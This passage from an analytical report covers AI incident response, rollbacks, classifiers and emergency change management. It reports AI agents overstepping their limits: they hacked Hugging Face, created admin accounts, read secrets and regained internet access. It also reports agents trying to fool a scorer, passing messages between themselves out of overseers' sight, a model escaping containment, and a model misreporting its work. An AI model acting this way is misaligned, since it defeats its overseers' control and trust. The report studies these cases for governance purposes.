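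### From one evaluation to a whole family of models

OpenAI's first stop was narrow, and the company widened it over the following ten days. On 19 July, responders knew of a problem with one evaluation. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI therefore had grounds for a much wider stop for only about a day before it began to act on them.

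Responders blocked new launches of ExploitGym by 20 July. In the first hours of that day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) with the main model and its derivatives. OpenAI doesn't explain what was still active between 23 and 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been handling a little traffic.

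| From | To | Time taken | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team sees the message board, about 26 May | Security alert, 27 June | about 32 days | No escalation |
| Security alert, 27 June | Security incident opens, 5 July | 8 days | Decision not to stop |
| Security incident opens, 5 July, 19:50 | Evaluations resume, 7 July | 1 to 2 days | Repairs |
| Evaluations resume, 7 July | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | about 12 days | No detection |
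| Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Recognition and decision |
| Responders begin stopping runs | Block on new launches, by 20 July | at most 30 hours | Execution |
| Block on new launches | Report that the model family is off, by 23 July | about 3 days | Execution and a wider decision |
| Report that the model family is off | End of all training and inference with the model, 25 July | about 2 days | Unclear |
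| End of all training and inference | Shutdown of one more checkpoint, 29 July | 4 days | Verification |

The last row shows why the response should include verifying the shutdown. Six days after staff reported that the model family was shut down, one of its models was still available. To confirm that a model is off, a company needs a complete list of the places where the model runs, and has to draw up that list before the emergency.

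### What the other accounts confirm

Wijk and colleagues can confirm little about the speed of OpenAI's response. They spent six days on site and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes this limit to OpenAI. The three researchers' scope excluded the events of 19 July and OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not see the technical report before it came out. CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI's lawyers, helped validate key findings, but the times from 12:03 on 19 July onwards come from OpenAI alone.

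The accounts mostly agree where they overlap. Wijk and colleagues date the launch of the ExploitGym agents to 8 July, a day after OpenAI says that cybersecurity evaluations resumed. Both dates can be right, since OpenAI may have restarted other tests first. The accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face believed that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

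Hugging Face's timeline starts earlier than OpenAI's account of the break-in. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. The dates differ mainly because Hugging Face also counts the agents' preparations on another company's infrastructure. The two companies also disagree about the timing of those preparations. Hugging Face has agents running commands with full control of an outside machine from 04:01 on 9 July, according to noze, while OpenAI has them first running code there at 08:30 and first gaining full control at 11:34. Hugging Face recovered logs from that machine, so its earlier time is probably more accurate. The discrepancy doesn't affect the response times, but it suggests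 that OpenAI's reconstruction could be off by several hours in places.

### How much of the delay was approval

The period from 26 May to 29 July lasted 64 days, and 54 of them (84%) had passed before the alert of 19 July. The last four days were spent on a checkpoint that OpenAI had overlooked. That leaves six days, about 9% of the total, when anyone could have been waiting for approval for a shutdown. The time lost to waiting was probably much shorter, because responders spent those six days investigating, rebuilding systems and tracing copies of the models.

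This conclusion depends on OpenAI's account of its own failure. The company blames weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings, and does not mention any dispute over whether to stop. If there was one, OpenAI had reasons to leave it out. Outside lawyers took part in the response, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena by late August.

Even so, a lower quorum would not have saved much time. On 27 June, a wider group might have done better than the on-call staff, provided that any one member could stop the run. A security engineer saw only the hacking expected in a test of hacking ability, but a specialist in model behaviour might have worried that agents meant to be isolated were writing to one another. OpenAI has since acknowledged that recognising such behaviour can require people from its alignment, safety, security and training teams.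 However, requiring all of these teams to agree before a stop would slow the next response.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

In response to these events, OpenAI introduced a rule in August for staff paged about an alert. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive. The alerts come from a system that monitors a model's written reasoning and actions. The most severe ones page staff at any hour, and those paged can end the experiment at once.

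The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra models, it covers every use of tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. The pause rule will also stop some runs unnecessarily. But a research run has no customers and staff can usually resume it, so stopping by default makes sense here.

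If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, responders would have had to pause the run by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets. Responders would still have needed to find the right runs, because another research model was also attacking OpenAI's systems that day in a separate evaluation.

The rule's effect on 27 June would have depended on the definition of "false positive". The responders found that the activity behind the alert was real but judged that it was no reason to stop. If an alert is false only when the activity did not happen, the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the agents took any data from Hugging Face. If an alert also counts as false when the activity seems harmless, the responders could still have decided not to stop.

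It is also uncertain whether the rule would have covered either alert. Both came from a conventional security tool, whereas OpenAI applies the rule only to the most severe alerts from its system for monitoring models' reasoning. The company is developing a severity scale to decide what requires escalation. Its examples include attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and OpenAI staff had seen signs of both by late May.

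OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may well be true, and a half-hour limit would then have left plenty of time to prevent the breach. But OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and they may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before.

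### When nobody answers the page

The half-hour rule depends on someone responding. In August, OpenAI was also working on a system that would automatically terminate evaluations if responders did not react to an alert within "a short period of time". It did not specify the period or mention training runs. Its longer-term aim is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

Automatic termination would matter most at times like 5 a.m. on a Sunday. A system that waited 15 minutes for an answer to the 19 July alert would have ended the run at 12:18 if nobody had responded. The company would have lost some test results, which it could have produced again later.

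The agents must not be able to reach a system that triggers termination when a page goes unanswered. The secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that could switch off a sensor could prevent the alert, so no page would be sent and the termination would not be triggered.

### Stopping a run and restarting it

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The protocol should specify which teams must respond and who decides whether to pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, notify other affected parties and approve restoration. In its shorter account, OpenAI promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". It did not name anyone for either role in August.

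Different people could reasonably hold the power to stop a run and the power to restart it. On 27 June, one responder who had doubts and the power to stop the run could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI needed someone to ask other teams what they had seen and wait for the answers. The engineers who had just repaired the package service were not well placed to do that, because they knew about the fault they had fixed but little about the agents' behaviour in May.

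OpenAI was more cautious about restarting after the second incident. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and tested its research systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The pause was also prompted by evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

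After the two weeks, OpenAI still held back its largest planned training run because it wanted more evidence of alignment first. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It also moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first, so the researchers best able to judge whether other work could safely resume were among the first to get their models back.

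### The new procedures in practice

Another escape tested these arrangements on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and OpenAI paused training again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. A deadline for deciding on a shutdown cannot prevent a failure in carrying it out.

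By late October, OpenAI had added more automated checks to the first stages of its response. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers that come before a person responds: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an agent that investigates further, and a final automated investigation. The extra layers should reduce false alarms that wake people up, but they also take time, and the responders' half-hour starts only when the page goes out.

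OpenAI's central stopping system, Control Room, now connects to every research workload that runs a model, so responders no longer have to search for copies of a model as they did in July. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to halt the models' output if Control Room goes down. A failure of Control Room should therefore cause an unnecessary stop rather than leave models running in an emergency.

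## Rollbacks, patches and access cuts at AI companies

OpenAI built Control Room to halt research workloads outright. A company with a public model seldom has to go that far, because it can change or restrict one part of the service and leave the rest running. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early list of the available measures, when most work on AI risk dealt with testing models before release. The list includes limits on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The paper also describes a process borrowed from cybersecurity, in which a company prepares, monitors, acts, and then recovers and learns.

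Companies need a range of measures partly because a company that can only shut a model down will hesitate to do so. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering a model's answers, and a high one for shutdown. Mild measures should also need fewer approvals, since a larger quorum can take longer to gather.

They want every company to write down who can order each measure, including who decides when senior people are unreachable, but they don't recommend how to divide that authority. They cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that preparation helped cut red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot. Companies publish little about whose approval each measure needs, and most of the evidence comes from what they disclosed after something went wrong.

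### Patching the system prompt

The quickest way to change a model's behaviour is usually to edit its system prompt. This doesn't require retraining the model or loading a different one onto the company's servers, and if the company stores the prompt centrally, new conversations can follow the edited text within minutes. To do this safely at short notice, engineers need a saved copy of the last prompt that worked, a set of tests that runs quickly, and a way to publish the edit on its own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on the customer's computer, and Anthropic withdrew a faulty prompt line in April 2026 by releasing a new version of the software. Customers who had not updated presumably kept the old line.

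Because a prompt is only text, one person with access can change it unless the company's systems prevent this. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok answered questions about business software and a baseball player's salary with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

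According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the remarks stopped within a few hours and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before giving an explanation. It then promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not explain how the change had got past the review or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out, what had happened to the staff involved.

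A worse incident followed less than eight weeks later. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to another part of the code reactivated obsolete instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The old instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Grok echoed extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

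xAI put the update's life at 16 hours, which means that it disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. (Engadget has the pause that evening, which would fit New York time.) Staff had noticed the bad answers in the morning, so even if they noticed only at noon, they left Grok running for another three hours. They began investigating at once and ran experiments to find the lines responsible. But Grok posts in public and few people would have suffered without it for an afternoon, so they should have stopped it first. xAI also removed the published line about political incorrectness that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

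The checks that xAI promised in May might not have caught the July change, because they covered edits to the prompt and the old instructions came in through other code. Publishing the prompt would not have helped if the published text left those instructions out. A reviewer has to see everything the model will receive, whichever file it comes from. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, criticizes "clear and significant gaps" in how xAI develops and reviews the model before release.

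Prompt changes can also go wrong after a proper review. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It passed several weeks of internal testing and went live on 16 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". An emergency patch may get an hour of testing, so a company should expect side effects and plan to replace it soon.

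### The GPT-4o rollback

When the fault comes from training, a rollback to earlier weights fixes it more thoroughly. The company must have kept the earlier version, along with a prompt and safeguards that suit it, and must be able to serve it to everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI used both a prompt patch and a rollback to undo an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

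The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new model was sycophantic, and besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

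Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Its managers weighed the favourable results against the testers' vague complaint and decided to launch, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

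The approval rules made that choice more likely. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Staff used tests of other misbehaviour, such as deception, mainly to track progress. Testers could say they felt uneasy about the model's personality, but their unease did not count as a reason to stop the launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers patched the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday 28 April, they began the rollback, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. By then, people had been using the update for about four days, the last day or so with the patch.

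OpenAI took about half of that time to recognise the problem and about a quarter to carry out the rollback. The remaining day, between Sunday and the start of the rollback on Monday, is the only part it could have spent waiting for approval, and it doesn't disclose whose agreement it needed. The slow rollback was easier to accept because the patch had already stopped the worst of the behaviour.

A rollback also removes the newer version's improvements. OpenAI had meant the update to improve GPT-4o's use of memory and give it fresher data. It could not easily have kept those improvements, because it suspected that the combination of changes, rather than any one of them, had caused the problem.

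OpenAI then changed its approval rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Testers' impressions can now be enough to block it, even when the A/B test results look good. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

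OpenAI seems to have kept its main promise when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was less lazy than its predecessor, but was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Under the rules of early 2025, OpenAI might well have released a model with these faults and good user ratings.

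All of these changes concern launches. OpenAI did not announce who can order a rollback or how bad the evidence must be before they do.

### Stricter classifiers

A safety classifier can block dangerous content without any change to the model. This is useful when an answer does harm as soon as someone reads it. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a filter that stops a model from explaining how to design a new pathogen. The filter has to act automatically because nobody could approve each block in time.

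If a company passes every request and answer through a classifier, engineers can make it stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks, which could take minutes. A new classifier takes longer because engineers first need examples of what to block and what to let through. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5, which followed the government-ordered suspension of that model, is an example. The safety team can judge whether a classifier catches the dangerous requests, but the product team is more likely to know how many harmless ones it will also catch.

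Stricter safeguards often block legitimate work. In *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026), developers complain that Claude Code refuses game work even when a client has commissioned it. Anthropic may enforce this through the model's training or instructions rather than a classifier, but a classifier tightened in a hurry could easily make the same mistake. Blocking legitimate work can be dangerous in an emergency, as when commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's own investigators in July.

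Filters can also fail to keep up with attackers. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters have worked well for six months. Then another company's powerful model leaks, and people use it to write prompts that get past the filters faster than engineers can patch them. The first company has to withdraw its model completely.

### Removing tools and limiting users

Taking away a tool limits what a model can do in the world but leaves it able to answer questions. If an agent is sending harmful emails, cutting its access to email stops the damage whatever the cause. Engineers can do this almost immediately if they have built each permission as a separate switch. The product team would normally have to agree, and large customers may expect to be consulted if their own software uses the feature. Even a mild restriction can break that software. For example, if a developer reduces the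 amount of text a model can take in, prompts over the new limit will fail. A capable agent may also find a way around a restriction. OpenAI's agents regained internet access by another route soon after the company rebuilt the package service in July.

Limits on users do the least harm to everyone else. A company can ban an account, cap the number of requests per hour, or restrict the model to a list of approved customers. Staff who deal with abuse can usually ban an account on their own authority, but a cap that affects every customer is also a commercial decision. To apply these limits, the company has to know who its users are, which is easy for paying customers but hard for people who reach the model through another firm's app.

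In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company raises its hourly cap in response to customer requests. The higher cap makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions. The harm began with an increase to one number, which many approval processes would have let through as routine.

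The list of approved customers can also become a weakness. The hypothetical company with the failing filters considers keeping these customers connected but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. Banning a user also does not take back information the user already has.

### Shutting a model down

Companies have shut models down quickly when few people relied on them. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had become abusive, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more software depends on them. Users' attachment to a model can also make companies less willing. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested even though a newer model had replaced it.

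A company therefore needs to arrange substitutes in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow the developer to withdraw a model and require safety-critical customers to have a fallback. They also recommend an exception to any guarantee of continuous service, because without one the developer is under pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon.

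Their most detailed scenario deals with approval at night. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to the questions, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%. One copy of the model has been hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. An automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m., the security team has concluded there has been a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader checks the written plan and shuts the model down without further authorisation.

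The automatic rule in this scenario relies on complaints, which are a poor signal because only about a tenth of the strange answers reach a person who could complain. Even if everyone who saw a strange answer reported it, the complaint rate, excluding ordinary complaints, would be around 1.5% in the first hour and would not reach 3% until about 3 a.m. A program that checked whether answers matched questions could have cut off access up to two hours earlier.

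The team in the scenario also will not roll back to an earlier model until it has checked whether that model behaves the same way. A company that rolled back automatically could replace one dangerous model with another. A shutdown can also be incomplete, as OpenAI's was in July. That risk is greater if a partner company has its own copy of the weights, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require such partners to comply with any withdrawal.

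### Faults that are hard to confirm

These measures help little until staff know that something is wrong and roughly where. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. The complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. It eventually found three causes. On 4 March, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. On 26 March, it had released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after an hour away. A bug made the tool clear it at every later turn, so the model remembered less and less of why it was doing what it was doing. The third cause was the word limit of 16 April.

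The changes reached different users at different times, so the symptoms seemed unrelated. The model's weights had not changed, as InfoQ notes in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so a rollback to an earlier model would have left all three faults in place. Anthropic restored the old reasoning default on 7 April, but the memory bug lasted until 10 April. Engineers often test a diagnosis by reversing a change and seeing whether complaints stop. When faults overlap, they can reverse a harmful change, see the complaints continue, and wrongly conclude that the change was harmless.

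The memory bug was especially hard to find. It had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions that engineers checked. They took over a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. In the meantime, customers had cancelled subscriptions, and some told the company they felt "gaslit", according to Fortune (2026).

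Small declines are difficult to measure even when engineers suspect them. Suppose a change reduces the share of programming tasks a model completes from 70% to 67%. If the company tests the two versions on separate samples, it needs about 1,900 tasks in each for the difference to be twice its standard error, the usual measure of random variation. Using the same tasks for both versions lowers this number, but many programming tests contain only a few hundred tasks.

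Anthropic had a similar experience in 2025. On 9 September, it announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had fixed two bugs. One had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 since 5 August and had become more common from 29 August. Anthropic was still investigating complaints about another model, Opus 4.1. On 12 September, it found that the second bug had also affected Opus 3, and said it had identified the causes of all the reported problems and put mitigations in place. It closed the incident on 17 September, about six weeks after the first bug appeared.

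| Fault | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April | about 4 days |
| Grok's remarks on South Africa | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | a few hours |
| Grok's obsolete instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours |
| First Claude bug of 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Second Claude bug of 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 5 September | 10 days |
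| Claude Code's lower reasoning default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code's memory bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

Grok's faults ended soonest because anyone could see them. Most of Claude's faults lasted for weeks, and a shorter approval process would not have reduced that time by much.

Outright failures are easier to deal with because software can count them. According to Anthropic's log *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), the company announced errors in the model at 10:34 UTC on 27 November 2026 and had deployed a fix by 10:40. But the first fix is not always enough. During an outage on 16 June, about 10% of requests to the company's Sonnet and Opus models failed. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the company announced a fix at 18:00 UTC and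 reported more errors 15 minutes later, and Opus 4.8 kept failing until 19:20. Emergency fixes in other software sometimes fail in the same way.

After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic decided to make some changes more slowly. It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt. Changes that might make the model less intelligent will also go through a waiting period and reach users gradually. More employees will use the exact version customers have. The slower process is sensible for a change meant to save time or computing power, but Anthropic does not mention an exemption for emergencies. If the testing rule covers every prompt change, it will delay urgent patches too. Returning to an earlier prompt should need less testing, because that prompt has already been in use.

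### Which recommendations companies have adopted

By late 2026, the large developers were doing much of what O'Brien and colleagues had recommended, though the paper may not be the reason. The researchers wanted dedicated teams with written plans and fixed thresholds for action. OpenAI has an incident response plan and a half-hour pause rule, although the rule covers only research systems. xAI promised a monitoring team in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all publicly explained the causes of their faults, and Anthropic also uses its logs to update customers during incidents.

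Companies have made less progress on authority and cooperation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly spelled out who has authority in an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommended secure channels through which companies could warn each other quickly, but after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it and OpenAI took four days to connect their investigations. It is harder to tell whether developers have secured the right to withdraw models from their customers, because contracts with the largest customers are usually private.

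O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, and they treat this as a precondition for their other recommendations. Companies that offer a model only through their own service or a trusted partner's already do this, but those that publish the weights give up that control.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

The emergency measures all depend on requests passing through computers that the developer or its partners control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot edit the system prompts of those copies, put a classifier in front of them, or switch them off. It can take down the download page, change the licence and release a safer version, but existing copies will still work. People who have the weights can also train the model further to remove its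 refusals. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

A developer loses control in the same way whether someone steals the weights or the model copies itself to outside computers. The leak in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario is so damaging because the company that lost its weights can do nothing about the copies, and a different company has to withdraw its own model.

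Cloud providers could help to some extent, because large models need a lot of computing power and most large-scale use runs in their data centres. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help to detect a harmful model, identify the customer running it and shut it down. This might work against a business that serves many people, but it would not work against a small group with its own hardware. Such a group could cause a disaster if the model is good at designing weapons.

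One advantage of open weights in an emergency is that no provider can block or withdraw them, which mattered to Hugging Face's investigators in July. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that there are good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access.

Publishing weights is nevertheless a loosening change that can't be rolled back. OpenAI wrongly approved the GPT-4o update but limited the damage to a few days by rolling it back. A company that publishes weights has no such remedy, so it has to do all of its checking beforehand, and a few more weeks of checking will usually do far less harm than a permanent mistake. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exploring other ways to let outside researchers study a model in depth, so that the developer can still withdraw it if the researchers find something dangerous.

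## Break-glass access and emergency change management

A company that keeps control of its model's weights can still lose hours waiting for permission to use that control. Organisations that run large computer systems have two standard ways of acting before everyone has approved. In emergency change management, a smaller group approves the change quickly and staff complete the record later. In break-glass access, one authorised person bypasses the usual access restrictions, the system logs what they do, and colleagues review it afterwards.

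### How an emergency change works

Many IT departments follow ITIL, a set of practices for running computer services. In its fourth version, ITIL 4, an emergency change is one that staff cannot put off, such as a security patch or a repair during an incident, according to Joe the IT Guy's *Emergency Change Management Drama*. A fifth version came out in January 2026, but it builds on the earlier guidance, according to Global Knowledge's *Announcing ITIL (Version 5)* (2026).

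An engineer first submits an ordinary request describing the problem and the proposed change. InvGate's *Emergency Change Management Process* then has the change manager convene an emergency board, made up of the regular board members who are available and have the expertise and authority to decide. Most of the time saved comes from not waiting for unavailable members. In the earlier example with five approvers, the first two replies took 0.9 hours on average to arrive, while all five took 4.57 hours.

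In an emergency change, the board approves one specific change, and the engineer normally makes it under their usual login. Nobody is given special access, so there is none to time-limit or revoke. ITIL 4 calls for the usual testing where possible but accepts less if time is short, and some of the documentation can wait. Reduced testing is the main danger, because hurried fixes have themselves caused serious damage. Emergency changes don't usually appear on the schedule that other teams consult, so someone has to tell those teams directly. Otherwise, two teams may change the same system at once.

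Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's version of the ITIL process, calls for staff to document and fully review an emergency change after making it. The *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011), from the US standards agency NIST, goes further and recommends that organisations write rules for quickly reviewing unscheduled changes, rolling back changes that cause problems, and analysing, testing and approving anything that staff did outside the process. Emergency patches often stay in place for a long time, so they are worth testing even when already in use.

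A team running late may be tempted to call its routine work an emergency, so InvGate recommends clear criteria for what counts as one. An AI company could base its criteria on potential harm, such as whether a model's answers could injure someone, rather than on how soon a manager wants the change.

NIST also lets organisations approve some types of change in advance, such as security patches from a supplier or the replacement of a broken part. Staff still test and document these changes before making them, but the board doesn't have to meet. At an AI company, a rollback to the last working version is a good candidate, unless it would remove a newer safeguard. Advance approval cuts approval latency to zero without anyone bypassing a control, but it only helps with emergencies that somebody foresaw.

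Software that enforces approval can delay an emergency change. For systems where a failure would do the most harm, NIST's catalogue of security controls calls for a tool that blocks changes until the designated approvers have agreed. The tool also highlights proposals that have waited too long, according to the copy in CSF Tools' *CM-3*. A company that installs such a tool has to register the emergency board as a valid approver, or the tool will block the engineer's change even if the board approves it within minutes.

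### Whether outside approval prevents failures

An emergency board is a faster version of an ordinary approval board, so it matters whether ordinary boards prevent failures in the first place. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, and grouped them by four measures:

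- how often they release changes;
- how long a finished change takes to reach users;
- how long they take to restore service after an incident;
- what share of their changes cause a failure that needs fixing.

The lowest-performing group, 12% of respondents, typically took a week to a month to restore service, and 46–60% of their changes failed. The top fifth restored service in under an hour, and at most 15% of their changes failed.

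Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. If half of the respondents worked under such a rule, about 17% of that half would be in the lowest group, compared with 7% of the other half. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data instead supported the idea that extra approvals slow releases, so teams release larger batches less often and more of their changes fail.

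This evidence is weaker than it looks because people described their own organisations at a single point in time, and nobody assigned approval rules at random. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so the failures may have come first. Two of the four measures are of speed, so slow approval helps put an organisation in the lowest group even if it has no effect on reliability. The report also says earlier research found heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that heavier approval went with fewer failures, but the rest of the passage suggests the wording is a mistake.

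Forrester's *The New Change Management*, a separate survey with similar results, found no correlation between sending every change to a board and better availability or fewer failures. It did find a strong correlation between effective change management and availability. The problem seems to be giving every change the same heavy review, rather than review itself.

These findings apply better to repairs of visible faults in AI models than to safety reviews before launch. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and someone has to repair it. That figure would not capture a model that helps one user in a million to build a weapon, so the survey provides little evidence on whether safety reviewers should approve a launch. The point about large batches also applies to AI models, since OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback removed good changes along with the bad.

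DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch errors early. *Streamlining change approval*, also from DORA, adds that the normal process should be fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies. This is sensible because engineers use the normal process every day and notice when it breaks, whereas they may not discover that a separate emergency process is broken until they need it. In DORA's survey, respondents with a clear approval process, whatever its form, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top-performing group.

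An AI company could probably follow this advice for system prompts and filters. It would be harder for whole models, because the ordinary review of a new model can take days of testing and cannot be streamlined to ten minutes. A company needs break-glass access for those cases, and for cases when the normal route has itself failed.

### How break-glass access works

Break-glass access is named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter in a book on secure systems, describes Google's version, which bypasses the system that decides who may do what. The chapter's main example is a bad update that makes this system refuse everyone, including the people who could repair it.

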